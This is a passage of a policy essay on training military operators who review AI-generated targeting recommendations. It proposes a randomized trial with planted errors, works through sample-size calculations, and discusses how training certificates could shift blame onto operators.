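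Operators can't update a database themselves. They can notice that a record is old if the display shows its date, but somebody else has to commission new imagery and enter the result.

Commanders also decide how much error to accept. Kahn and colleagues side with later reporting, which suggests that early accounts of Lavender reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. This is not settled, but if they are right, a perfectly trained reviewer who applied the approved threshold would have cleared the same names as targets.

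Operators most need the authority to refuse. An officer will soon stop refusing if a superior routinely overturns her decisions, whatever she rehearsed in training. She may also suffer moral injury, which a source cited by Pluis and colleagues describes as knowing the right decision but being unable to choose it. A course that sharpens her judgement without giving her any power over the outcome could put her in that position.

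### How to test the programme

An army could run a trial of this programme more easily than a trial of soldiers' conduct in the field, because the software records every decision and the instructors know which decisions were right.

The researchers would randomly assign whole crews either to take the programme or to get the usual training on the system and take the programme after the test. The test would look like an ordinary exercise, and crews would not be told that it counted. Every crew would review targets, and some of the recommendations would be wrong.

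The main result would be the share of wrong recommendations that crews approved. To plan the size of the trial, the researchers need a guess at this share without the programme. The only figures from a military population come from the West Point experiment, in which wrong advice misled an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the comparable public. Suppose that ordinary crews approve 18% of wrong recommendations and that the programme halves this to 9%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that does not exist (5% significance). The number of decisions needed in each group is then roughly

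7.85 × [0.18 × 0.82 + 0.09 × 0.91] ÷ (0.18 − 0.09)² ≈ 222,

where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance. A slightly more exact formula gives 225.

That figure holds only if decisions are independent, and decisions by the same crew are not, because a careful crew tends to be careful every time. The intra-crew correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if decisions within a crew are no more alike than decisions by different crews, and 1 if they are identical. With ten wrong recommendations per crew and a correlation of 0.1, the researchers must multiply the figure by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9.

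| Wrong approvals with usual training | With the programme | Independent decisions per group | Decisions per group, ten per crew | Crews per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 9% | 225 | about 430 | 43 |
| 8.3% | 4.15% | 530 | about 1,010 | 101 |

If operators are already as hard to mislead as the cadets, the trial needs more than twice as many crews. Testing each crew on more wrong recommendations would reduce the number of crews only a little. With 20 per crew instead of ten, the trial in the first row would still need 33 crews in each group, and no number of recommendations would bring that below 23. Few headquarters have 86 crews to spare, so allies might have to run the trial together. The Pentagon's testing office would be a natural choice to run it, but the Arms Control Association notes that this year's budget request would cut the office by two-thirds.

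The researchers must count wrong refusals as carefully as wrong approvals, because a crew that refused every recommendation would make no wrong approvals. If one recommendation in five is wrong, each crew also sees 40 right ones. With 43 crews in each group and the same correlation, the trial could reliably detect a rise in wrong refusals from 10% to about 17%, but would often miss a rise to 13%. The published results should give both error rates and leave commanders and the public to weigh them, because different people die when a crew approves the flour warehouse than when it refuses the rocket store. In some of the planted errors, the software should label a military site as civilian, and a few clinics should be missing from the screen.

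The crews should repeat the test after four and eight months, with new errors each time. If the benefit fades as fast as it seems to have in Chicago, the army needs refreshers more than a longer course.

The same trial could test whether ethics training changes what operators do. The researchers could give one group of crews technical lessons on the system's failures, a second group lessons on the law and civilian harm, a third group both, and a fourth neither. Forty-three crews would receive each kind of lesson and 43 would not, so the trial could measure each effect without recruiting more crews. It would be too small to show reliably whether the two kinds of lesson strengthen each other.

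### Does training operators shift the blame onto them?

Critics can fairly say that an army could use a training certificate to deflect blame after a disaster. If it has trained Holt, it can tell the public that a qualified person approved the strike, without mentioning the officials who neglected the database or cut the staff. American policy makes this easy. Under the Pentagon's AI principles, personnel remain responsible for how they use AI, and the Senate committee's draft bill calls for systems that let "commanders and operators" exercise "ultimate human responsibility", but neither specifies how much of the responsibility belongs to the commander.

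*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes a "moral buffer" that weakens responsibility when a machine takes part in a decision. An officer could feel little responsibility when she approves a strike and still be blamed after the investigation.

The objection is sound when an army offers a course instead of time, data or reviewers. It is a weaker argument for leaving people untrained. Holt has to approve or refuse targets whether or not she is trained, an untrained officer would be unlikely to escape blame for a wrong strike, and the flour merchant's workers benefit whenever she catches a mistake.

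The army can also protect the operator by having her certificate state the conditions in which she passed, for example 40 sites a shift, records with visible dates and the power to defer, instead of declaring her competent in general. If a commander then gave her 200 sites, the log would show that he had gone beyond what anybody had tested. The American directive already requires commanders to use weapon systems in a manner consistent with their testing, certification and operator training, but Congress or the department would have to apply this rule to targeting software. The Senate draft's requirement to keep records of target selection data would help investigators reconstruct what she could have known.

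Fear of blame can distort an operator's decisions. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people condemn harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An operator who fears an inquiry therefore has a reason to refuse sound targets as well as doubtful ones. Investigators should judge Holt by whether she made the checks her conditions allowed, and should ask her commander why she had only three minutes.
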